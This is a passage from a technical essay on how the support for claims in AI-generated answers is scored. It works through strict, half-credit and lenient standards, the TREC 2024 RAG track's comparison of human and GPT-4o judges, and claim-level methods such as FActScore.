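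Missing evidence is harder to establish than contradiction. One passage is enough to show that a source contradicts a claim, but an annotator has to read the whole source to be sure that it contains no support. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take hours to check against the research literature. An annotator may also not understand the source well enough to judge. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), which compares parts of Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources, annotators can tick an "I'm Uncertain" box when a document is too technical for them. AIS annotators can flag such items, which then don't count toward the score. If annotators could only answer "yes" or "no", they would have to guess, and they would reject some sentences they had not understood.

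## How the all-or-nothing rule turns claim errors into sentence errors

Under the strict standard, a text's score also depends on how many claims its sentences contain. A sentence with four claims has four chances to fail, so a low error rate among claims can become a much higher one among sentences, and higher still among whole answers. The calculations used here to estimate the size of this effect are illustrations. Some use published data, but they are not results from the studies that supplied it.

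### If errors were independent

Let p be the share of claims that the evidence supports, and k the number of claims in a sentence. Suppose each claim has the same chance p of having support, whatever happens to the others. A sentence passes only if all its claims have support, so the chance of passing is p multiplied by itself k times:

Share of sentences that pass = p^k

Share of sentences that fail = 1 − p^k

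Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. If 95% of claims had support, about 80% of such sentences would pass (0.95^4.4), so 20% of sentences would fail although only 5% of claims do. An answer of eight such sentences has about 35 claims, and about 84% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

| Claims without support | Sentences that fail (4.4 claims) | Answers with a failure (eight sentences) |
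|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 30% |
| 5% | 20% | 84% |
| 10% | 37% | 98% |
| 20% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A system could get about 1.2% of its claims wrong and keep its failure rate at 5% if each sentence is judged separately, but only about 0.14% if each eight-sentence answer is judged as a whole.

The formula treats every sentence as if it had the average 4.4 claims, but real sentences have more or fewer. This variation makes little difference here. If half the sentences had one claim and the other half had 7.8, 19% would fail instead of 20%.

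The chance of support also varies from claim to claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked the claims automatically. About 94.5% of claims had support when they asked for 100 words, and 90.5% when they asked for 500. With 4.4 independent claims per sentence, that four-point drop would raise the sentence failure rate from 22% to 36%.

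The formula also assumes that annotators make no mistakes, but their mistakes can compound too. If an annotator wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, a sentence with 4.4 supported claims would wrongly fail about 9% of the time.

### When errors cluster

The least realistic assumption is that claims fail independently. In one example from Min and colleagues, a biography of John Estes contains a sentence about the actor William Estes, and all four of the sentence's claims fail for that reason. In another, a sentence in a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia says she appeared in two programmes, which Wikipedia does not support. The sentence also implies that each programme is a TV show, and the annotators marked those claims as irrelevant because they depend on the unsupported ones. Irrelevant claims count as failures in the published score.

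Without independence, we can still calculate limits. Take 100 sentences with four claims each, and suppose 20 of the 400 claims lack support. If those claims fill whole sentences, only five sentences fail. If each is in a different sentence, 20 fail. For sentences of equal length, the general rule is:

1 − p ≤ share of sentences that fail ≤ k(1 − p), up to a maximum of 100%

The independence formula gives 18.5% in this example, close to the upper limit, because rare errors seldom fall in the same sentence by chance.

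The lower limit depends on every sentence having the same number of claims. Suppose 50 sentences have one claim each and another 50 have nine each, and 25 of the 500 claims lack support. Those 25 claims could all fit into three of the nine-claim sentences, so only 3% of sentences would fail even though 5% of claims lack support.

The ChatGPT biographies allow a test of independence. Wikipedia supported 58% of their claims, and 40% of their sentences were mixed. A sentence is mixed unless all its claims have support or none do, so independent errors would give:

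Share of mixed sentences = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.58 and k = 4.4, the predicted share is nearly 90%, more than twice the observed share. Leaving out the irrelevant claims raises p to about 0.645, but the prediction is still above 80%.

Differences in the number of claims per sentence could explain part of the gap, because a sentence with one claim can't contain both correct and incorrect claims. To explain the whole gap, the number would have to vary very widely. For example, six in ten sentences could make a single claim while the others averaged nine or ten.

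Errors cluster partly because ChatGPT is less accurate about some people than others. Its claim accuracy fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for the rarest. If errors were independent, 62% of sentences would be mixed at the first rate and 54% at the second. Both figures are still above 40%, so errors probably also cluster within biographies.

Human-written sentences give a similar result. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to split Wikipedia sentences into claims, and annotators checked each claim against the web pages that Wikipedia cited. In one part of the dataset (949 claims in 349 sentences), 55.8% of claims had full support. If each claim's support were independent of the others, about 20% of sentences would have full support, but 33.0% did. Each sentence had two to six claims, and even the most uneven mix of those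 counts would raise the prediction to only 26%.

These sentences aren't representative of Wikipedia as a whole. Kamoi and colleagues removed sentences that a model judged fully supported, along with very simple and very long ones, and kept 16.3% of the original set. Removing fully supported sentences probably makes errors look less clustered than they are.

### How strongly neighbouring errors are linked

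Two studies measured whether one unsupported claim tends to follow another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that in the smallest Qwen3 language model tested, a claim that came after an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to lack support as one that came after a supported claim. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but its errors were more likely to come in runs.

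Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies, and almost none between claims further apart. When they changed a date in the first sentence of a biography and had the model continue from there, the rest was no less accurate than before.

The two results are closer than they look. In Chakrabarti's 8-billion-parameter model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. This 21-percentage-point difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2. Zhao and colleagues also measured each claim against the average for its own biography, which removes the clustering that occurs because some people are harder to write about than others.

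To see what a given correlation does to the strict score, suppose each claim depends only on the one before it, with correlation r. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one fails is (1 − r)(1 − p), so:

Share of sentences that pass = p × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)]^(k − 1)

With 95% of claims supported and 4.4 claims per sentence, the results are:

| Correlation between neighbouring claims | Sentences that fail | Eight-sentence answers with a failure |
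|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 60% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.1 barely changes the strict score, but the same model matches the 40% share of mixed sentences from ChatGPT only with a correlation of about 0.7. The independence formula may therefore be fairly accurate for one system and badly wrong for another, and an evaluator can't tell which without labels for both claims and sentences.

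The share of non-factual claims in failed answers does not show on its own whether errors cluster. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, 60.4% of answers contained a non-factual claim, and on average about half the claims in those answers were non-factual. Strong clustering could explain these figures, but so could independent errors if the answers had only two or three claims each.

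### How partial credit changes the ranking

Let F be the share of sentences with full support and P the share with partial support. The scoring formula, with its weight w for partial support, then becomes:

Score = F + wP

The strict and lenient scores therefore differ by P, and so do the two unsupported rates. If a report gives both rates, readers can work out how many sentences had partial support.

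If sentences have equal length, there is also a simple link to claim accuracy. Let s be the average share of supported claims in a mixed sentence. Then:

Share of claims with support = F + sP

Half credit therefore matches claim accuracy only if mixed sentences are, on average, half right. In the ChatGPT biographies, the average share of supported claims in mixed sentences, s, could range from about 0.23, if a typical mixed sentence had one supported claim, to 0.77, if it had one unsupported claim. The strict standard would fail between 51% and 73% of sentences, compared with 91% if claim errors were independent.

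The weight can also decide which system comes first. Systems A and B tie when F_A + wP_A = F_B + wP_B, which gives:

w = (F_A − F_B) ÷ (P_B − P_A)

Suppose two systems have the following results:

| System | Full support | Partial support | No support | Strict score | Half-credit score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 67.5% | 85% |

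The two systems tie at w = 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4, where both score 64%. System A leads at any lower weight and system B at any higher one. A has more fully supported sentences, while B has half as many unsupported ones. An editor who has to rewrite every imperfect sentence might prefer A, and a reader who mainly wants to avoid complete inventions might prefer B.

If one system scores higher than another under both the strict and lenient standards, it also scores higher at every weight in between, because each score changes linearly with w. Readers can therefore check whether the ranking depends on the standard if the evaluator publishes F and P for every system.

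### Longer sentences fail more often

Two systems can make the same 60 claims, three of them unsupported, and have different strict unsupported rates. One might write 30 sentences with two claims each, and the other ten sentences with six each. If the three unsupported claims are in different sentences, the first system has a rate of 10% and the second a rate of 30%.

If 95% of claims are correct and errors are independent, the strict standard fails 5% of sentences with one claim, 14% with three, 26% with six and 40% with ten. The lenient standard fails a sentence only if every claim in it lacks support, so it has the opposite bias. Long sentences almost always pass because they contain at least one claim that the evidence supports.

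The number of claims also depends on who counts them. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) found 678 claims in 311 sentences, mainly from ChatGPT answers, or about 2.2 per sentence. That is half the figure for the ChatGPT biographies. Biographies may contain more facts per sentence, but the rules for splitting also differ. Wang and colleagues point out that "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king" could be one claim or two. Min and colleagues got eight claims from the sentence about Ylona Garcia, including the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show. Splitting off such easy claims raises k but may also raise p, so nobody can safely combine an error rate from one study with a claim count from another.

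Whole answers show the same length effect. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested two systems that used GPT-4 with different search methods to answer questions about European data protection law. Their claim error rates were almost equal, at 2.9% and 3.0%, but the first averaged 13.5 claims per answer and the second 6.9. At least one claim was wrong or unsupported in 30.9% of the first system's answers and 20.1% of the second's. If claim errors were independent, the expected rates would be 33% and 19%, so the difference in length is enough to explain the gap.

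Answer length can reverse the ranking of two systems. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model in two agent programs, WorkBuddy and Pi. They counted a claim as hallucinated if outside evidence refuted it and the system's own research did not support it. WorkBuddy had a higher share of hallucinated claims than Pi, 0.92% against 0.62%, but fewer of its answers contained a hallucination, 27.4% against 41.7%. WorkBuddy's answers averaged 42 claims, while Pi's averaged 127.

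### Splitting a sentence changes its score

A writer can raise a strict score without correcting anything. Splitting the Chicago sentence into two, one for the city and one for the year, would raise its score from zero to 50%, but the year would still be unsupported.

In a longer text, the gain from splitting depends on how many sentences are mixed. If six of ten sentences are fully supported and four are mixed, the strict score is 60%, the half-credit score is 80%, and the lenient score is 100%. If the writer splits each mixed sentence into a supported part and an unsupported part, 10 of the resulting 14 sentences pass, and all three scores become 71%.

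Splitting a mixed sentence into its supported and unsupported parts always raises the strict score, so a system can score higher by writing short, separate statements. Splitting a wholly unsupported sentence in two lowers the score because it adds another failure.

The Wikipedia data from Kamoi and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They labeled a sentence fully supported if all its claims had been labeled fully supported, unsupported if all had been labeled unsupported, and partially supported otherwise. The sentence and claim results therefore come from the same human judgments.

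| Unit | Full support | Partial support | No support | Strict score | Half-credit score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% | 33.0% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Claim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 55.8% | 64.9% | 74.0% |

Scoring separate claims instead of whole sentences raised the strict score by almost 23 points, lowered the lenient score by almost 14, and raised the half-credit score by less than five. The three scores still differ because annotators found only partial support for 18.2% of the claims.

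## Three-level judgments scored strictly, with half credit and leniently

At the TREC 2024 RAG track, human judges rated whole sentences on a three-level scale, and the organisers published how often the judges chose each label. Readers can therefore score the same judgments strictly, with half credit or leniently, which neither the biography study nor the averaged five-level ratings allow.

### What the assessors judged

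The competing systems used a collection of about 113 million web passages to answer questions from Bing search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Each team divided its answers into sentences and could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. NIST's annotators, whom TREC calls assessors, judged 45 submissions on 36 topics. They made 10,907 judgments, each comparing a sentence with the first passage it cited. On 22 topics they judged without seeing a suggested label, and on the other 14 they first saw a label chosen by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. GPT-4o labeled the sentence-passage pairs for all 36 topics.

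*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* used the labels full, partial and no support, much like those in a 2023 audit of AI search engines. Its definition of no support is oddly strict, because the passage has to be "completely irrelevant" as well as support no part of the sentence. A passage about the right person that supports nothing in the sentence fits neither this definition nor the one for partial support. Assessors who followed their definition literally should have chosen "no support" less often than GPT-4o, whose instructions leave out the irrelevance requirement, but the assessors chose it nearly twice as often.

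The organisers score with half credit. In the three-sentence example from the first section, strict scoring would lower weighted precision (points per citation) from 0.75 to 0.5 and weighted recall (points per sentence) from 0.5 to 0.33. Lenient scoring would raise them to 1 and 0.67.

### One set of labels, three unsupported rates

On the 22 from-scratch topics, the assessors judged 2,752 sentences fully supported, 1,652 partially supported and 2,338 unsupported. For the same 6,742 pairs, GPT-4o assigned these labels 3,110, 2,421 and 1,211 times respectively. The unsupported rates in the table are calculated from the paper's label counts and do not appear in the paper itself.

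| Judge and topics | Partial support | Strict unsupported rate | Half-credit unsupported rate | Lenient unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, 22 topics from scratch | 24.5% | 59.2% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, same 22 topics | 35.9% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| Assessors, 14 topics with GPT-4o's label shown | 25.8% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, same 14 topics | 31.9% | 50.9% | 34.9% | 19.0% |

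The assessors' from-scratch labels give an unsupported rate of 59% under the strict standard and 35% under the lenient one. GPT-4o's rate drops further, from 54% to 18%, because it chose the partial label more often, and the gap between the strict and lenient rates equals the share of partial labels. Changing the standard has a larger effect here than changing the judge. The judges' rates differ by about 5 points under the strict standard, 11 with half credit and 17 under the lenient standard.

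The strict standard thus brings the overall rates closest together, which might suggest that people and models agree best about full support. The breakdown of their labels gives a more complicated answer. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a shorter version of the same study, give the share of from-scratch pairs for each combination of labels:

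| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

Under the strict standard, the judges disagree about 26.1% of pairs. GPT-4o passes 15.7% that the assessors fail, and the assessors pass 10.4% that GPT-4o fails. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the overall rates, which differ by only 5.3 points. Two judges can therefore report similar unsupported rates while failing many different sentences. Under the lenient standard, GPT-4o and the assessors disagree about slightly fewer pairs, 25.3%, but GPT-4o passes 21.0% that the assessors fail, and the reverse is true of only 4.3%. Fewer disagreements cancel out, so the rates differ by 16.7 points.

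Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the rates themselves. Thakur and colleagues ranked the submissions by each judge's half-credit scores and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For weighted precision on the from-scratch topics, tau was 0.88, so the judges put about 94% of pairs of submissions in the same order. For scores on individual topics, tau fell to 0.47, or about 73% of pairs. GPT-4o's labels may therefore be good enough to compare systems across many topics, but they are much less dependable for a single answer.

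These rankings all use half credit. The published tables don't give each submission's label counts, but researchers could download the support assessments from NIST's data page *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) and check whether strict or lenient scoring would change the order.

### Cohen's kappa and the middle label

The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of from-scratch pairs. Some of those matches would occur even if the judges ignored the text, because both use "full support" often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

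κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions it actually used. The assessors chose full support for 40.8% of pairs and GPT-4o for 46.1%, so both would choose it for 0.408 × 0.461, or about 18.8%, of pairs. Partial support adds 8.8% and no support 6.2%, for a total of 33.9%. Kappa is then (56.0 − 33.9) ÷ (100 − 33.9), or about 0.33, which means the judges achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

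If the middle label were the whole problem, merging it with one of its neighbours should remove most of the disagreement. The strict standard merges partial support with no support, and the lenient standard merges it with full support. The agreement figures for three labels are published, while the rest of this table follows from the published breakdowns:

| Labels compared | From scratch: agreement | From scratch: kappa | GPT-4o's label shown: agreement | GPT-4o's label shown: kappa |
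|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 56% | 0.33 | 72% | 0.57 |
| Strict: full support or not | 74% | 0.47 | 82% | 0.65 |
| Lenient: any support or none | 75% | 0.37 | 82% | 0.53 |

Both mergers raise agreement on from-scratch topics by almost 20 points, but having fewer labels also makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa, which corrects for this, improves clearly under the strict standard but very little under the lenient one. Even after merging, the judges disagree on about a quarter of the pairs.

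Thakur and colleagues conclude that disagreements occur mainly over partial support. At least one judge chose that label in 83% of the disagreements, compared with the 65% expected if each judge had used each label just as often but at random. But GPT-4o matched the assessors' no-support labels least often, agreeing with 39% of them, compared with 49% of their partial-support labels and 75% of their full-support labels.

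GPT-4o is also more lenient than the assessors mainly at the lower boundary of the middle label. Between full and partial support, the disagreements are almost even, with GPT-4o giving the higher label in 9.8% of pairs and the assessors in 8.9%. Between partial and no support, GPT-4o gives the higher label in 15.1% of pairs and the assessors in only 2.8%. The judges seem to have different thresholds for how much a passage must support before it counts as partial support. Much of the disagreement therefore involves the middle label, but in 7.4% of pairs one judge found full support and the other found none.

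Ordinary kappa penalises a disagreement between those opposite labels no more than one between neighbouring labels. A weighted kappa that matches half credit, by counting neighbouring labels as half a disagreement, is about 0.43 for the from-scratch topics.

When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement rose to 72%. Disagreements between neighbouring labels fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.4%, while disagreements between full and no support hardly changed (7.4% to 7.6%). Thakur and colleagues suggest that the assessors may have accepted the model's label in borderline cases and overruled it when they saw a plain mistake. But the two conditions used different topics, which may explain some of the increase in agreement. Agreement with a label that the assessor has already seen is also weak evidence that the label is correct.

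### Checking the disagreements again

The organisers sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and had another person label them from scratch. On topics where the original assessors had not seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%, and chose the third label in 18%. On topics where the assessors had seen it, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 52% of cases and with the assessor in 37%. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, also labeled the sample, using GPT-4o's instructions.

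| New judge | Topics | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with original assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent person | GPT-4o's label shown | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o's label shown | 0.46 | −0.06 |

These kappas can't be compared with the 0.33 for all pairs, because the sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. A new judge that agrees with GPT-4o on a pair must therefore disagree with the assessor. Llama's −0.20 is largely due to how often it agreed with GPT-4o.

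Thakur and colleagues take the result as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result is a reason not to treat the original assessors' labels as the correct answers. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is reliable, because the independent judge rejected GPT-4o's label in about half of the disputed cases. Even if the independent judge had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, the judge would have matched GPT-4o on roughly 78% of all from-scratch pairs and the assessors on roughly 70%.

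The independent judge also chose full support more often than either GPT-4o or the assessors, for 50% of the sample. Across all the from-scratch disagreements, GPT-4o chose it for 36% and the assessors for 24%. The independent judge favoured full support, the two models partial support and the assessors no support. With only one independent judge, it's hard to know whether that person's leaning was any more correct.

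Both the assessors and GPT-4o made mistakes. Some assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one assessor chose no support for a sentence that described Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19, although the passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Assessors also sometimes chose full support when the passage offered none, perhaps because they already knew the facts. GPT-4o missed unsupported details late in a sentence, confused police with security specialists, and chose partial support when the passage only shared the sentence's theme. This last error would help explain why it chose partial support so often.

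But some of GPT-4o's generous labels seem right. One answer sentence said that growing up had made Swift "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices", and the passage quoted a source who called her "way less naive". The assessor labeled the sentence as having no support, while GPT-4o labeled it as having partial support. GPT-4o's label fits the written definitions better because the passage backs at least part of the sentence.

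Whether a model judges claims more or less generously than people do may depend on the model and its instructions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human annotator labeled 102 claims, and the newer GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 applying the "overstated" criterion in its instructions more strictly than the annotator did in borderline cases. GPT-4o's generous scoring in 2024 is therefore not a safe basis for correcting other models' scores.

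Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-Judge* that a model judge may favour answers written by itself or a similar model. The 2024 results for three of the organisers' baselines show no obvious sign of this bias, although three baselines are too few to rule it out. GPT-4o's labels raised the weighted precision of the GPT-4o baseline by 0.09 compared with the assessors' labels, but raised that of the Command R+ and Llama 3.1 baselines by more, 0.14 and 0.16.

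### Several citations, or none

The organisers had both judges read only the first cited passage because judging every one would have cost too much. This let them cover more topics, but a sentence that needs two passages can look only partly supported. For example, a sentence in one answer cited three passages for the claim that Swift's relationship with John Mayer suffered from their 11-year age gap and left her feeling taken advantage of. The first passage mentioned the age gap and Mayer's reputation as a playboy but not Swift's feelings, so both judges chose partial support. A magazine passage elsewhere in the collection reported that the age gap strained the relationship and that Swift felt her naivety had been exploited. If either of the other two cited passages contained the same information, the sentence should have been judged fully supported.

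Reading more of the cited passages together could only add support, so the unsupported rates for sentences with citations are likely to be too high under every standard. If a second passage completes the support for a partly supported sentence, the strict rate falls. If it supports part of an otherwise unsupported sentence, the lenient rate falls. The half-credit rate falls in both cases.

The first-citation rule also weakens weighted precision, which the organisers intended as a penalty for citing too much. A sentence with 20 citations, 19 of them useless, scores the same as a sentence with one good citation if its useful citation comes first.

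Farzi and colleagues test a harsher rule, modelled on the measures used in another TREC track. A language model answers yes or no for each citation, and a sentence counts as supported only if every answer is yes. If the Chicago sentence cited one page for the city and another for the year, it would fail under this rule and get half credit at TREC 2024, but *MedCite* annotators would judge it fully supported.

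TREC gives any sentence without a citation a score of no support, even if evidence for it exists. The Taylor Swift answer includes an uncited sentence about her relationships often involving age gaps that led to complications. It scores zero, although passages cited later in the answer mention the 11-year gap with Mayer and report that another boyfriend, Jake Gyllenhaal, "could feel the age difference". The rule is reasonable if the aim is to make systems show their sources, but it means the score measures citation as well as support.

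The rule for uncited sentences can greatly change a system's rank. One submission based on GPT-4o ranked fifth of 45 by weighted precision (0.698) in the assessors' from-scratch judgments. Roughly a third of its sentences had no citation, and it fell to joint 23rd by weighted recall (0.445). Farzi and colleagues leave uncited sentences out of the denominator, so a system could avoid failures under their rule by leaving its riskiest sentences uncited.

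The overall unsupported rates also depend on how uncited sentences are counted. Based on the answer lengths in the 2024 results, the answers for the 22 from-scratch topics contain roughly 8,200 sentences, so the 6,742 labels apparently cover only sentences with citations. If the other 1,400 or so counted as unsupported, the unsupported rate from the assessors' labels would rise from 59% to about 66% under strict scoring, from 47% to 56% with half credit, and from 35% to 46% under lenient scoring.

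The unit isn't always a single sentence either, because teams divided up their own answers. One "sentence" in the study is actually two, the first about Gyllenhaal and the second about Swift's relationships with people her own age, such as Joe Jonas. The assessor rated the pair as fully supported, while GPT-4o rated it as partially supported. The quoted parts of the cited passage concern only Gyllenhaal, so the two judges could have agreed on each sentence separately and still differed on the pair.

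### The 2025 results

The 2025 track kept the three labels, half credit and the first-citation rule, but replaced short queries with requests several sentences long. For 17 of these requests, Upadhyay and colleagues report support scores from both NIST's assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

GPT-OSS 120B again gave higher scores than the assessors did, with a higher weighted recall for every submission that both judged. The best submission scored 0.84 with the assessors and 0.95 with the model, and the worst scored 0.03 and 0.09. Upadhyay and colleagues consider the model a reliable substitute for assessors when ranking submissions, and most of the ranking was similar. But one submission scored 0.48 with the assessors and 0.79 with the model, which moved it from 17th place to sixth.

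An answer could be well supported but incomplete. The best-supported submission scored lowest for vital information among those that assessors checked for it. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), the team made this submission by joining retrieved text and refining the result. Adding a refiner to the team's main system raised its weighted precision from 0.578 to 0.690. The team reports that coverage did not change. This is true of one set of automatic scores, but the assessors' score for vital information fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.18.

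Upadhyay and colleagues don't publish label counts for 2025, so readers can't re-score the results as they can for 2024. They can only calculate limits. If S is a half-credit score, the identity F + wP from the previous section gives:

2S − 1 ≤ strict score ≤ S (and never below 0)

S ≤ lenient score ≤ 2S (and never above 1)

The best submission has a half-credit score of 0.84, so its strict score must be between about 0.69 and 0.84. A submission with a half-credit score of 0.5 could have a strict score anywhere from zero, if every sentence had partial support, to 0.5, if half the sentences had full support and the rest had none.

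## Judging smaller units than the sentence

A partial-support label shows that something in a sentence lacks support, but not what or how much. An evaluator can avoid the label by splitting the sentence into claims and judging each one, as with the city and the year in the Chicago sentence. Min and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method, FActScore, in 2023.

### How FActScore works

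FActScore takes each answer a system writes, splits it into claims and checks every claim against a chosen source:

Score of one answer = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

FActScore of a system = average score of the answers it gave

The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies checked against Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting the assumptions.

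The study used 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from different parts of the world and from very famous to obscure. Three systems each wrote a biography of every person. One of them, OpenAI's InstructGPT, also drafted the lists of claims. Annotators then corrected the lists, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, labeled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, and the cost came to about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two people labeled the same claims.

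| System | Questions answered | Claims per answer | Annotator agreement | FActScore | Score if refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 96% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 90% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 88% | 71.5% | 64.9% |

These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest. The last column is calculated from the published label counts. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, and ChatGPT refused about one request in seven. If those refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 16 points to 8.

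Min and colleagues also automated the method, and most later studies rely on automatic versions. Their program came within two points of the human score for each system, but they had to use a different variant for PerplexityAI than for the other two systems.

### Two objections to judging whole sentences

Min and colleagues reject both of the usual ways to judge a mixed sentence, one that contains both supported and unsupported claims. They argue that the definition of partial support can be subjective, which can lead to low agreement. The all-or-nothing standard avoids that problem but gives no credit for the supported claims in a mixed sentence, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were mixed. In their example, 66.7% of the claims in one answer are supported and 10% in another, yet the all-or-nothing standard gives both answers zero.

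The unit also affects how much less accurate a system seems on obscure subjects. PerplexityAI's score was 50% lower for obscure people than for famous ones when Min and colleagues counted claims, and 64% lower when they counted sentences.

The objection to strict scoring is convincing if the aim is to measure how much of a text is right. The objection to partial labels needs more evidence than the agreement rates in the table. In FActScore, two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, but Rashkin and colleagues' annotators agreed about nine times in ten when they applied a yes-or-no rule to whole outputs. The texts and sources were different, so these rates don't show which unit is easier to judge. The FActScore annotators also labeled claims from a shared list, so their rates leave out any disagreement about how to split the text, although the people who corrected InstructGPT's lists changed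 them often.

### Clauses compared with whole summaries

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether judging smaller units makes human scores more consistent. The study used 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. Annotators either rated a whole summary for faithfulness or gave a yes-or-no judgment on each clause, and these judgments were averaged to score the summary. Three people judged each summary under each method.

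The table gives the average standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. For the last set, the researchers stopped the summarising models from copying long phrases from the article.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
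| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods put the summarising systems in the same order, so judging clauses made the scores more precise without changing which system came first.

Some of the improvement may come from a change of annotators, because the whole-summary ratings for the science fiction stories, where the spread fell most, came from an earlier study that used different people. A small spread in scores also doesn't mean that annotators agree about individual clauses. As with the judges at TREC, two annotators can reject different clauses and still arrive at similar scores.

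The experiment compares clauses with whole summaries, so it doesn't show that clauses are better than sentences. Krishna and colleagues chose clauses because the sentences in their summaries held too much information, and they say they did not vary the choice between sentences and phrases. Judging each sentence separately might have reduced the spread just as much. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports very similar results for sentences and claims on a related task, deciding which statements need checking. It uses sentences as its main unit because splitting them takes much more computing time.

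Judging every clause of a long summary also takes people a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each annotator had judged a random half of the clauses. The summaries' ranking stayed close to the one from full annotation (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. Judging half the clauses works for an average score but not for an all-or-nothing verdict on a summary, because if only one clause is wrong, the annotator has an even chance of missing it.

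### Do annotators notice one wrong claim?

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) provide more direct evidence about sentences in *Averaging Bias*. They took about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful and used a language model to split each into claims, about five on average. Five other models then checked every claim against the source. If the annotators had applied the strict standard, their label for a sentence should depend on its worst claim. But in all ten comparisons (five models on two datasets), the labels correlated more closely with the average of the claims' scores than with the lowest score.

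This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models' own mistakes compound under the strict rule. The worst-claim score could therefore match the human labels poorly even if every annotator had been perfectly strict.

The researchers therefore looked for sentences that annotators had accepted but in which all five models rejected the same claim. These made up 13.9% of the accepted sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. A person checked ten from each dataset and confirmed the error in four from the first and five from the second. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. Another called a disorder "rare", although the source did not. If the confirmed share held for all flagged sentences, about 5% of accepted sentences would contain an unsupported claim, but 20 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

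A strict instruction may therefore not produce strict labels. Some sentences that Fan and Gardent's annotators passed may also contain an unsupported detail. An annotator judging the whole sentence can overlook the resolution number, which they would have to look at if the sentence were split into a list of five claims.

### What a claim loses outside its sentence

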